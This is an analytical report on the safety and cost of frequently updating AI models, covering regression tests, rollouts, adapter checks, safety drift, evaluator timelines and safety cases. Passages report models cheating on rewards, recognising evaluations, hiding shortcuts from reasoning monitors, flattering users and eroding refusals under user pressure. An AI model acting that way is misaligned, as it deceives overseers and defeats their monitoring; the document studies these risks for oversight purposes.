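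Quick tests can also make a worse model look better. *MinT* describes an experiment in which AI coding agents searched for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark. The agents screened each training recipe on a small set of tasks and ran the full benchmark only on promising ones. The eleventh version got the highest score yet on the quick test but scored 48.58% on the full benchmark, below the tenth version's 48.89%, so Mind Lab rejected it. A later version passed both stages and reached 50.79%, compared with 46.28% for the original model.

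The 0.31-point gap between the tenth and eleventh versions may be noise, but the record score on the quick test didn't carry over to the full benchmark. Mind Lab says this is because the quick tasks can differ from the full benchmark. Selection may also have contributed, because when many candidates take a small test, the best score is often partly luck. A service that chooses checkpoints several times a day with the same short test would face the same problem. It could run occasional full checks on a second set of questions that it never uses to choose checkpoints.

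Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three faulty changes got past the company's checks in March and April 2026. None of them changed the model's weights, but they show how hard it is to trace a decline in quality to its cause.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, but users objected, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

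On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages. It had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a regression. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the reports suggested a general, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Updating the weights every five hours as well would have added about 225 possible causes between 4 March and 20 April. Anthropic has since promised broader tests, longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence. These precautions are sensible, but a trial lasting several weeks is incompatible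 with daily updates.

### Releasing an update to some users first

In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for problems and then gradually raises the share. It can also run an A/B test, which assigns users to the old or new version at random and compares their reactions. Both methods expose the model to requests that the developer didn't think to test.

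Small trials can miss small drops in performance. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) analyses a rollout in which both versions process the same cases and someone then establishes the right answers. With 600 cases, the provider can detect a drop of 1.7 to 3.4 points, depending on how often the versions disagree, if it accepts a false-alarm rate of about 16%. Detecting a one-point drop takes thousands of cases.

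A/B tests can use users' reactions, such as whether they keep an edit, instead of checked answers. Because the two versions serve different users, the test needs the larger sample sizes given for separate questions. If a service handles ten million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, it needs about six hours to collect 25,600 reactions, even if every request produces one. That is longer than Composer's update cycle, although the service could speed up the test by including more users.

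User reactions also measure only what users notice and care about. Trial users liked the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew because it flattered users. A trial may also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs on average once in 100,000 requests, a trial of 100,000 requests has a 37% chance of missing it. Other faults take time to show, such as when the model writes code that works today but is hard to maintain.

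Rollback limits the damage from a bad update, but the provider first has to find a good version to restore. If one of the last 50 updates caused a sudden drop in performance, the provider can test the middle version, rule out the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat, which takes about six rounds of testing. A slow decline has no single faulty update to find, so the provider has to decide how much recent learning to give up. Restoring old weights also doesn't repair code that customers have already accepted from the faulty version.

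### What changes with a million variants?

A developer can afford thorough tests for one shared model but not for a million private variants. A test that could detect a one-point drop costs $20, so running it weekly would cost about $85 per user per month. A 100-question check would cost about $2 per user per month, but it could find only severe damage, because a variant would have to lose six correct answers and gain none for the drop to meet the usual 95% threshold. A 5% false-alarm rate would also flag up to 50,000 undamaged variants every week.

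Testing a random sample is cheaper than testing every variant. If a provider thoroughly tests 300 variants and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all variants are faulty, but if a million customers each have their own variant, 1% is still 10,000 customers. Mind Lab found no unreadable files among the 256 adapters it checked from its catalogue of a million, but by the same calculation, the whole catalogue could still contain more than 11,000.

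Pooling results across variants is a better way to find faults in the shared training method. A provider could ask each of the million variants one question, for about $5,000 in total, and detect an average drop of less than 0.1 points. But it would learn almost nothing about any particular variant, so it would still need some check on each one.

*MinT* describes several inexpensive automatic checks. The server accepts an adapter only if its base model, rank, file layout and modified layers match the running service. Users can't select a version until its files are complete, and each saved version stays fixed, so the service can return to an earlier one. These checks block broken or mismatched files, but an adapter that has learned the wrong behavior would still pass them.

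The provider could also limit how much an adapter may change, for example by lowering its rank. But Thede and colleagues found that reducing forgetting this way also reduced learning. Even a tiny adapter can have large effects, as did the one with only 13 trained numbers.

Limits on what the model can do with its answers may therefore offer better protection than limits on the weights. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) gives the example of a support assistant that can explain a refund but can't issue one without a separate check. In the online shop, ordinary software could recalculate every invoice total that the assistant writes. This would catch many pricing errors, whichever update caused them.

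The shop also knows better than the provider what its variant must get right. It could supply 50 examples, including some that require whole cents, and the provider could run them before every update to the shop's adapter. Few individual users would write such tests, so the provider might instead reuse past requests where the user accepted the answer, though an accepted answer isn't always correct.

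Some customers would rather have a model that doesn't change. InfoQ (2026) reported that after the problems with Claude Code, users asked Anthropic to at least tell them when it changed the standing instructions. One user pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the model directly, but in an automated process it can go unnoticed until three tasks later. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka observe that no team can keep a hosted model completely constant, because the software and routing behind it can change at any time.

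Keeping an old adapter available costs little, but it works properly only with the base weights it was trained on. A provider that also updates the shared base model must either keep every old base in service for customers who want stability or retrain and retest those customers' adapters each time the base changes.

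## What safety review does each update need?

Every update needs at least an automatic safety test, because the new weights may fail a test that the old ones passed. Outside experts have recently had between a few days and three weeks to review a new model, so a provider that updates every few hours could send them only an occasional checkpoint. Lighter checks could cover the updates in between if each change is small, but such checks are poor at detecting slow drift, rare failures and models that behave well only when they suspect a test.

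### Does an old safety result carry over?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can change the weights that produce the refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse such requests.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of two open models on 3,000 harmless examples of following instructions, then tried a standard set of harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

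They explain the fragility with an idea from earlier work, the safety basin. If $S(\theta)$ is the share of harmful requests that succeed with weights $\theta$, the basin is the connected region around the original weights where

$$S(\theta) \le S_{\text{threshold}}.$$

Refusal rates stay high inside the basin and drop sharply at its edge. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests both before and after an update may therefore have moved much closer to the edge.

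The training examples that did the most damage were those with the largest gradients, where the model's own answer differed most from the answer in the training data. In many of these, the training answer was very short, while the model normally writes long ones. When Bach and colleagues trained only on examples with middling gradients, the success rates rose to just 5.8% and 4.9%. This filter needs no special safety data, but it may work less well for learning from users. Users correct the model when its answer differs from what they wanted, so the filter could discard some of the most useful corrections.

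Composer and similar models learn from rewards, which carry a different risk. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that learned to cheat on its coding rewards also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. Safety training on chat prompts then made the model look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Composer's deliberately broken tool calls were a mild case of cheating on rewards. A provider that trains on live rewards therefore has good reason to run safety tests on agent tasks, which cost far more than tests on chat questions.

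The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. This is only mildly reassuring, because it doesn't show whether later training can remove those properties.

### Measuring drift

By a model's disposition, Kaplan means its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. He measures drift as

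$$D = A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{ref}},$$

where $A$ is the percentage of answers that a second AI model judges to be aligned. To find out how small a drift his test could detect, he created drift of known strength. He fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The reference was the same model trained only on correct answers.

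The main test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down resources or access it didn't need. The table shows the drift in percentage points with the model's step-by-step reasoning on and off, along with the share of new medical questions the model answered harmfully.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
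|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model looked almost unharmed until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. But its weights had already changed at lower percentages, and measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A provider that tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have approved the model trained on 75% harmful answers, and a customer who switched off reasoning to save money would have received a much worse model.

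A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift, so shortening a model's reasoning, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026, is less likely to expose drift than turning reasoning off.

These were small models, and live feedback is unlikely to be three-quarters harmful, but the results on the tests' precision probably apply more widely. With reasoning on, the test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, answers varied more, and the smallest detectable drift rose to between 6.5 and 11 points. In a separate test of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drop was between 11 and 23 points. After training on correct medical advice alone, the model's refusal rate on those requests fell from 87% to 79%, but with so few requests Kaplan couldn't tell this drop from chance.

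A service's behaviour can change under the same model name. In a 2026 study that Kaplan cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can assign to new versions. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

### Passing a test before an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no test of a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after its next update. They start with a set $O$ of forbidden pairs, each a question $x$ with an unacceptable answer $y$. A model $f_\theta$ is aligned in the ordinary sense if

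$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in O.$$

It is robustly aligned if this still holds after one training step on some dataset, whatever the size of the step. The proof shows that a model can have the first property without the second, even if the data are harmless and the tester can ask unlimited questions. Two models with different weights can give identical answers, but because training acts on the weights, the same update can leave one model safe and make the other unsafe.

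The team also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, but failed them after a single harmless update. Larger models could contain more of this hidden behaviour.

Bakman and colleagues trained these models to fail, so the experiments don't show whether or how often ordinary training produces such models. The result matters most where someone may have tampered with a model, or where its weights change without a test. A provider that tests every new checkpoint, as Cursor does, checks the weights that users will get. But if a system merged lessons into the weights almost continuously, as Baseten proposed, users would often get answers from weights that nobody had tested.

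Screening the training data can't replace testing the trained model. "Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research" (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### How many updates fit into one review?

Before a major release, developers often let outside organisations test the model. These include METR (a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities), the UK's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio (which specialises in biological risks). The table shows documented testing times and how many updates Composer's five-hour cycle would produce in that time.

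| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Testing time | Five-hour updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week | 34 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks | 72 to 101 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 101 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo Research | less than a week | under 34 |
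| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 38 |

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, collects these times from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen checked some of the entries. The times listed may not be typical, because many developers don't disclose theirs. The list also leaves out developers' own tests.

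Safety reviews seem to have become shorter. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before its launch. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

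A model can already change during its safety review. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January.

A provider could keep the two-week review and still ship every five hours by running 67 reviews at once, but each checkpoint would reach users two weeks late. If every review needed six people, the provider would need about 400 reviewers. The delay would also undermine on-policy training, because users would be reacting to weights 67 updates older than the ones in training. Fully reviewing only one checkpoint in 67 would be far cheaper, but users would then receive the other 66 after automatic tests alone.

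### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they are very rare. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total with no others. A model that passes could still average up to 100 failures a day on a service with ten million daily requests.

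The computing cost is manageable for short questions. At the half cent per answer assumed for regression tests, 300,000 answers would cost $1,500 per update, or about $219,000 a month for 146 updates. A group of GPUs producing 128,000 tokens per second, Reiner Pope's figure for a full batch, would finish them in under 80 minutes. Agent tests would cost much more. At the $0.08 to $1.86 per run that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated, 300,000 runs would cost $24,000 to $558,000 per update.

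Judging the answers is harder than producing them. In Kaplan's study, the AI model that sorted refusals from compliance agreed with reviewers on 71 of 72 replies. If it mislabeled one answer in 72, it would get about 4,200 of 300,000 wrong, while a tested model that failed once in 100,000 answers would produce only three real failures. People would have to check the flagged answers, and they would not see any real failures that the judge missed.

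The trials must also resemble real use. If a model misbehaves only after several hours of working as an agent, testing it on 300,000 short questions will not reveal the problem.

Spreading the trials over many updates would save money. With about 4,500 trials per update, a provider would accumulate 300,000 in two weeks. If none of them failed, it could conclude that the average failure rate for that period was below 1 in 100,000. But the newest checkpoint would have had only 4,500 trials, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,500. A fault introduced by the latest update could therefore be more than 60 times as common as the two-week upper bound.

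### What makes a developer reassess a model?

Most company frameworks call for a full reassessment when a model's capabilities rise or on a set schedule, so companies don't have to repeat it for every small update. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Its 2025 version sets alert thresholds below those levels to allow for progress before the next round of tests. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

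Anthropic publishes risk reports on a schedule, including one in February 2026 and another in August that covered February to July. If it updated a model every five hours, Anthropic would have to account for about 880 updates in a report like the second one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, identifies flexibility as the basic design principle of Anthropic's current policy. This gives the company considerable freedom to decide how closely to examine a small change.

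The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI law, is more demanding. A company that signs it must update its risk assessment when it has reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. A model updated every five hours would go through 134 updates in that time.

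The cost under the Code therefore depends on whether a small update undermines the earlier justification. A sensible reading is that some do and others don't, and the developer would need evidence for each update that it changed nothing important. Five-hour releases would be impossible if every update undermined the justification, but if none did, a company could change its model completely in small steps without a new assessment.

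Outside evaluators might need less access for small changes. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access. At the lightest, evaluators can only question the model and receive minimal information about it, which the team suggests might be suitable for a minor update. For large jumps in capability, evaluators would get partial or full access to the model's inner workings. Lighter access would make reviews of small updates cheaper, but Bakman and colleagues prove that questioning a model can't predict its behaviour after the next update.

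To use a trigger based on capability, the developer must keep measuring whether the model has reached the threshold, and this is becoming more difficult. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of skills that could speed up AI research, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these skills are also getting harder to measure. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that models have reached the ceiling of Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't detect further improvement.

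In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic and METR can disagree about whether a few major models crossed the threshold, they would find it much harder to tell which of 880 small updates did.

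### How light could a review be?

The full review of a major release is too large to repeat for every update. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control, resistance to misuse and the model's tendency to cheat in more than 90 pages. Most of this work would add little after an update that made a coding assistant slightly better at keeping its edits short.

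According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. A provider could treat small updates the same way by defining how far the model may change, automatically checking that each update stays within those limits, and ordering a new review when one doesn't. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an article from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), calls such limits drift bounds and also recommends logging what each update taught the model.

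Kaplan's test would be a cheap way to check behaviour. His three sets contain 395 questions. Asking each question twice with reasoning on and twice with it off takes 1,580 answers. This costs about $8 at the same half-cent price, or about $32 if every answer reaches his limit of 8,000 tokens. The cost is low because the test has limited precision. On models whose answers vary more, detecting a drift of 5 points would take 50 to 140 carefully written questions. Detecting a drift of 1 point would take 25 times as many, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision.

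A provider can also examine its model's internal activity. Kaplan used a method by Nghiem and colleagues that finds directions in that activity associated with particular traits and tracks movement along them. In their tests it separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, and in Kaplan's experiment it detected drift that reasoning had hidden from the behavioural test. But further training may change how the model represents a trait, so that the old direction no longer measures it. AIGI points out that researchers have no mature methods for tracking such internal structures through repeated updates.

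Mathematical limits on the weights would offer stronger assurance. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region $T$ around the current weights in which every possible version of the model meets a chosen standard:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Here $\phi$ measures errors on an existing task and $\delta$ is the largest average error allowed. If the region for one weight runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and an update would move that weight to 1.3, the method sets it to 1.1 instead. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or the training method, so the developer doesn't need to check the error limit again after each update. Because the method works directly with the weights, the proof about hair-trigger models doesn't rule it out.

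The method is a long way from use on frontier models. The team tested it on recognising handwritten digits and small photographs, detecting hate speech and adapting a model to other languages. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the developer can check only a sample of cases. It also covers only what the developer can score on such a sample, and nobody has a good formula for scoring behaviour such as not deceiving people in long conversations. If a model must meet several standards, its weights must stay inside the regions for all of them, which leaves less room to learn.

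Customised models need even cheaper checks. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests cost about 18 cents per variant, so a weekly check of a million variants would cost $175,000, or about 75 cents per variant each month. This would catch an adapter that had lost most of its refusals but miss a drop of less than about 11 points. Kaplan's full test, run the same way as for the shared model, would cost about $8 million a week.

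These checks could be combined, with automatic tests before each release and a periodic full review to catch what the tests miss. The full review can cover more than one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a month-long assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A model updated every five hours would change 134 times during a four-week review, so the review's conclusions would have to cover how a company trains and monitors its models, not just one checkpoint.

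### Small changes and suspicious models

The case for lighter review assumes that many small updates add up to a small change, which depends on their directions. For updates of equal size, the expected distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of updates if they all point the same way, but only roughly with the square root of that number if they point in random directions. If the edge of the safety basin were 100 steps away and the model took one step every five hours, updates in the same direction would reach it in about three weeks, while random ones would take almost six years.

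Learning from users can easily push a model's behavior in one direction. AIGI describes a coding assistant whose users sometimes object when it refuses a request about security flaws. Most of them have legitimate reasons and are pleased when the assistant gives in. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant refuses a little less after each update, even though nobody is attacking it. The same pressure may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

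Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference version helps with this problem, as it does with ordinary regressions, but only if the reference was safe and the test covers the behaviour that is drifting. In Kaplan's broader test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change even though two of the seven clearly had.

The results of a full review may also go out of date quickly. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure whether a more capable AI would work against its overseers, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She is discussing AI progress in general, but the same doubt applies to a half-yearly review of a model that changes every day.

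Tests also lose value if the model recognises them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and detect that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because, according to Kaplan, the model appeared to recognise the evaluation and Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop. Such experiments would be especially hard to fit into a five-hour cycle.

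Frequent testing could make this worse. If a provider runs the same tests on every checkpoint and releases only the checkpoints that pass, some of those released will be safer, but others may just be better at recognising the questions. Kaplan found no sign of this in his results, where the questions that looked most like tests showed as much drift as the others. But he used small models, and the risk is greater with more capable ones.

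Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is cheating or suspects a test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a training mistake at Google damaged this evidence. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A provider that retrained its model several times a day would have many more chances to make such a mistake, which would weaken the monitoring it relied on to catch other problems.

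### When safety depends on limited ability

A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. It can rest on what the model is unable to do, on what it is unwilling to do, or on safeguards that would stop it. As a rough approximation, the risk is

$$R \approx p_{\text{able}} \times p_{\text{tries}} \times p_{\text{uncaught}}.$$

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model could carry out a serious act of sabotage, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it. These invented numbers give a risk of 1 in 2,000. If training raises the first figure to 20%, the risk becomes 1 in 100, even though the model is no more hostile and the safeguards are no weaker.

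METR's assessment of Anthropic's models depends heavily on the first factor. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

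This review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but made no redactions. After seeing examples left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Learning after release is especially likely to undermine a safety conclusion that depends on the model's limited ability, because that learning is meant to make the model more capable. Most updates would improve ordinary skills such as editing code, and a single five-hour update would probably add much less capability than a new base model. But an agent that gets better at long software tasks may also get better at sabotage, and training on experience could teach it which actions monitors flag. The developer would need to measure these abilities separately, since ordinary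 coding scores wouldn't show them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much work an update could create. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to evade monitoring. Other parts of the argument depend on how the models were trained and on tests of their alignment. A weight update can affect all of these, so Anthropic would have to show that the earlier evidence still applied. Its arguments about internal monitoring should be less affected by small updates, provided the model doesn't become good enough to avoid detection. Among the limitations of its case, Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability and the possibility that a model recognizes tests without this being detected.

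Even without five-hour updates, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes a gap the company found in its safety classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which had gone unnoticed for eleven months. At Composer's pace, eleven months would span about 1,600 updates.

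### Proposals for more review

The proposals of late 2026 would generally add review, though some would suit frequently updated models better than the current testing periods do. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Under the plan, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), these evaluators would help assess the training process as well as finished models. This makes sense for routine updates because one team could check how the company collects feedback, sets rewards and approves checkpoints, without having to start a new review every five hours.

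Anthropic has begun to carry out the plan. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The company can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, which is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's earlier review. Gyges objects that METR is too small and has too many social ties to AI companies to be a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The lack of a veto answers only part of this criticism.

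The White House is also pressing for outside checks. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. If the auditors examine those controls rather than individual models, frequent updates would add little to their work.

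Other measures would slow development directly. Cotra noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

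Between 288 and 432 five-hour updates would fit into that wait. One small update wouldn't make a model much stronger, so it probably wouldn't trigger the wait, but several hundred together might. To apply such a rule to a model that keeps learning, regulators would have to compare it with a fixed earlier version and decide how much total improvement counts as a new model.

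## When is it cheaper to store what was learned outside the weights?

At late-2026 prices, text is almost always the cheaper place to store what one person has taught a model. For a company that sends millions of requests a month, an adapter can cost less, but only if it replaces most of the text and the provider charges little extra to serve it.

### What text does well and badly

The simplest text memory is a set of saved notes, like the one about whole cents. If the notes grow too long, software can search them and add to the prompt only the passages that seem relevant, a method called retrieval. Users can also put everything into the prompt, up to the model's limit. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a limit of a million tokens for the company's recent models, with no surcharge for long prompts.

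All three methods leave the weights unchanged, so users can still share batches and a new note needs no safety review. The programmer from the online shop can read, correct or delete her notes, whereas removing one lesson from an adapter usually means retraining it without that lesson. Her notes will also work with the next base model, but an adapter would need to be retrained.

A model uses a long prompt less reliably than a short one. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model questions about fictional patients. It answered 87.4% correctly when the prompt contained only the right patient's record, and 65.5% when it contained ten patients' records. With retrieval, the best score was 75.4%, even though searches returning ten passages succeeded at least 95% of the time. Much of the remaining loss probably came from giving the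 model fragments instead of a whole record.

Retrieval can also cost more than it saves. The passages differ from one request to the next, so the provider can seldom reuse a cache for them. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 per million for cached input, and $2.50 per thousand searches. One search that returns five passages of 1,000 tokens therefore costs 5.25 cents, the same as reading 52,500 cached tokens. If the collection is smaller than that, including all of it in each prompt is cheaper, as long as requests arrive often enough to keep the cache in memory.

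Some skills are hard to write down. An experienced engineer at the shop may recognise badly structured code without being able to state the rule she is applying. The software could save examples of her decisions, but each one would take up space in every prompt, and a prompt can hold only so many. Training can use thousands, which is a good reason to change the weights even where storing text is cheaper.

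### The break-even point

Suppose that a service supplies $n$ tokens of stored text with each request, at an average price of $\bar p$ per token. An adapter that replaces the text costs $T$ to train and $E$ to test at each of $U$ updates a month, $G$ a month to store and load, and $s$ extra for each request. The adapter becomes cheaper when the number of requests per month exceeds

$$R^* = \frac{U(T+E)+G}{n\bar p - s}.$$

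If $s$ is larger than $n\bar p$, the adapter never pays for itself, however heavy the traffic.

OpenAI has published prices for most of these terms for GPT-4.1, an older model. It charges 50% more for a fine-tuned version, which adds $1 per million tokens of new input and $4 per million tokens of output. A request with 2,000 tokens of new input and 500 of output costs 0.4 cents more. Cached text costs $0.50 per million tokens, so fine-tuning saves money on this request only if it replaces more than 8,000 tokens of cached text.

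If an update replaces 20,000 tokens, it saves 0.6 cents per request. Training on 2 million tokens costs $50 at OpenAI's price. Assuming testing costs another $25, the update pays for itself after 12,500 requests. A company that sends 100,000 requests a day would recover the cost on the first day, while the programmer, at 1,000 requests a month, would need more than a year.

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, so new customers can no longer choose to fine-tune its models. Existing customers can still train models for some months, and can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

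Estimating the costs for a current flagship requires some assumptions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million new input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from a cache. Anthropic usually charges twice the normal input price to store text in the cache for an hour. Its price list has no entry for adapters, so the table below uses GPT-4.1's training price of $25 per million tokens and the earlier storage and memory costs for a model the size of Kimi K2. The table also assumes that the adapters are updated weekly and cost nothing extra per request to serve.

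| | Programmer | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | 2,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| Requests per month | 1,000 | 2 million |
| Times the cache is written per month | 100 | 200 |
| Monthly cost of text | $3.56 | $20,160 |
| Adapter rank | 1 | 64 |
| Training data per update | 100,000 tokens | 20 million tokens |
| Test questions per update | 100 | 3,900 |
| Monthly cost of training | $11 | $2,170 |
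| Monthly cost of testing | $35 | $1,350 |
| Monthly storage and GPU memory | $0.58 | $2,880 |
| Monthly cost of adapter | $46 | $6,400 |

The programmer's adapter costs 13 times as much as her notes, mostly because of a weekly test that could find only severe damage. Cheaper training would barely reduce the adapter's cost. The low price of cached reads saves her little, because 90% of what she pays for text goes to writing it to the cache again at the start of each session.

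The company's adapter costs about a third as much as its text, but this saving could easily disappear. It is 0.7 cents per request, while the rest of each request costs 3.6 cents, assuming the same 2,000 tokens of new input and 500 of output. A 20% markup for serving an adapter would cancel the saving, and OpenAI's markup on GPT-4.1 is 50%. Tests on agent tasks would add at least $6,100 a month at the lowest price calculated earlier, and about $145,000 at the highest.

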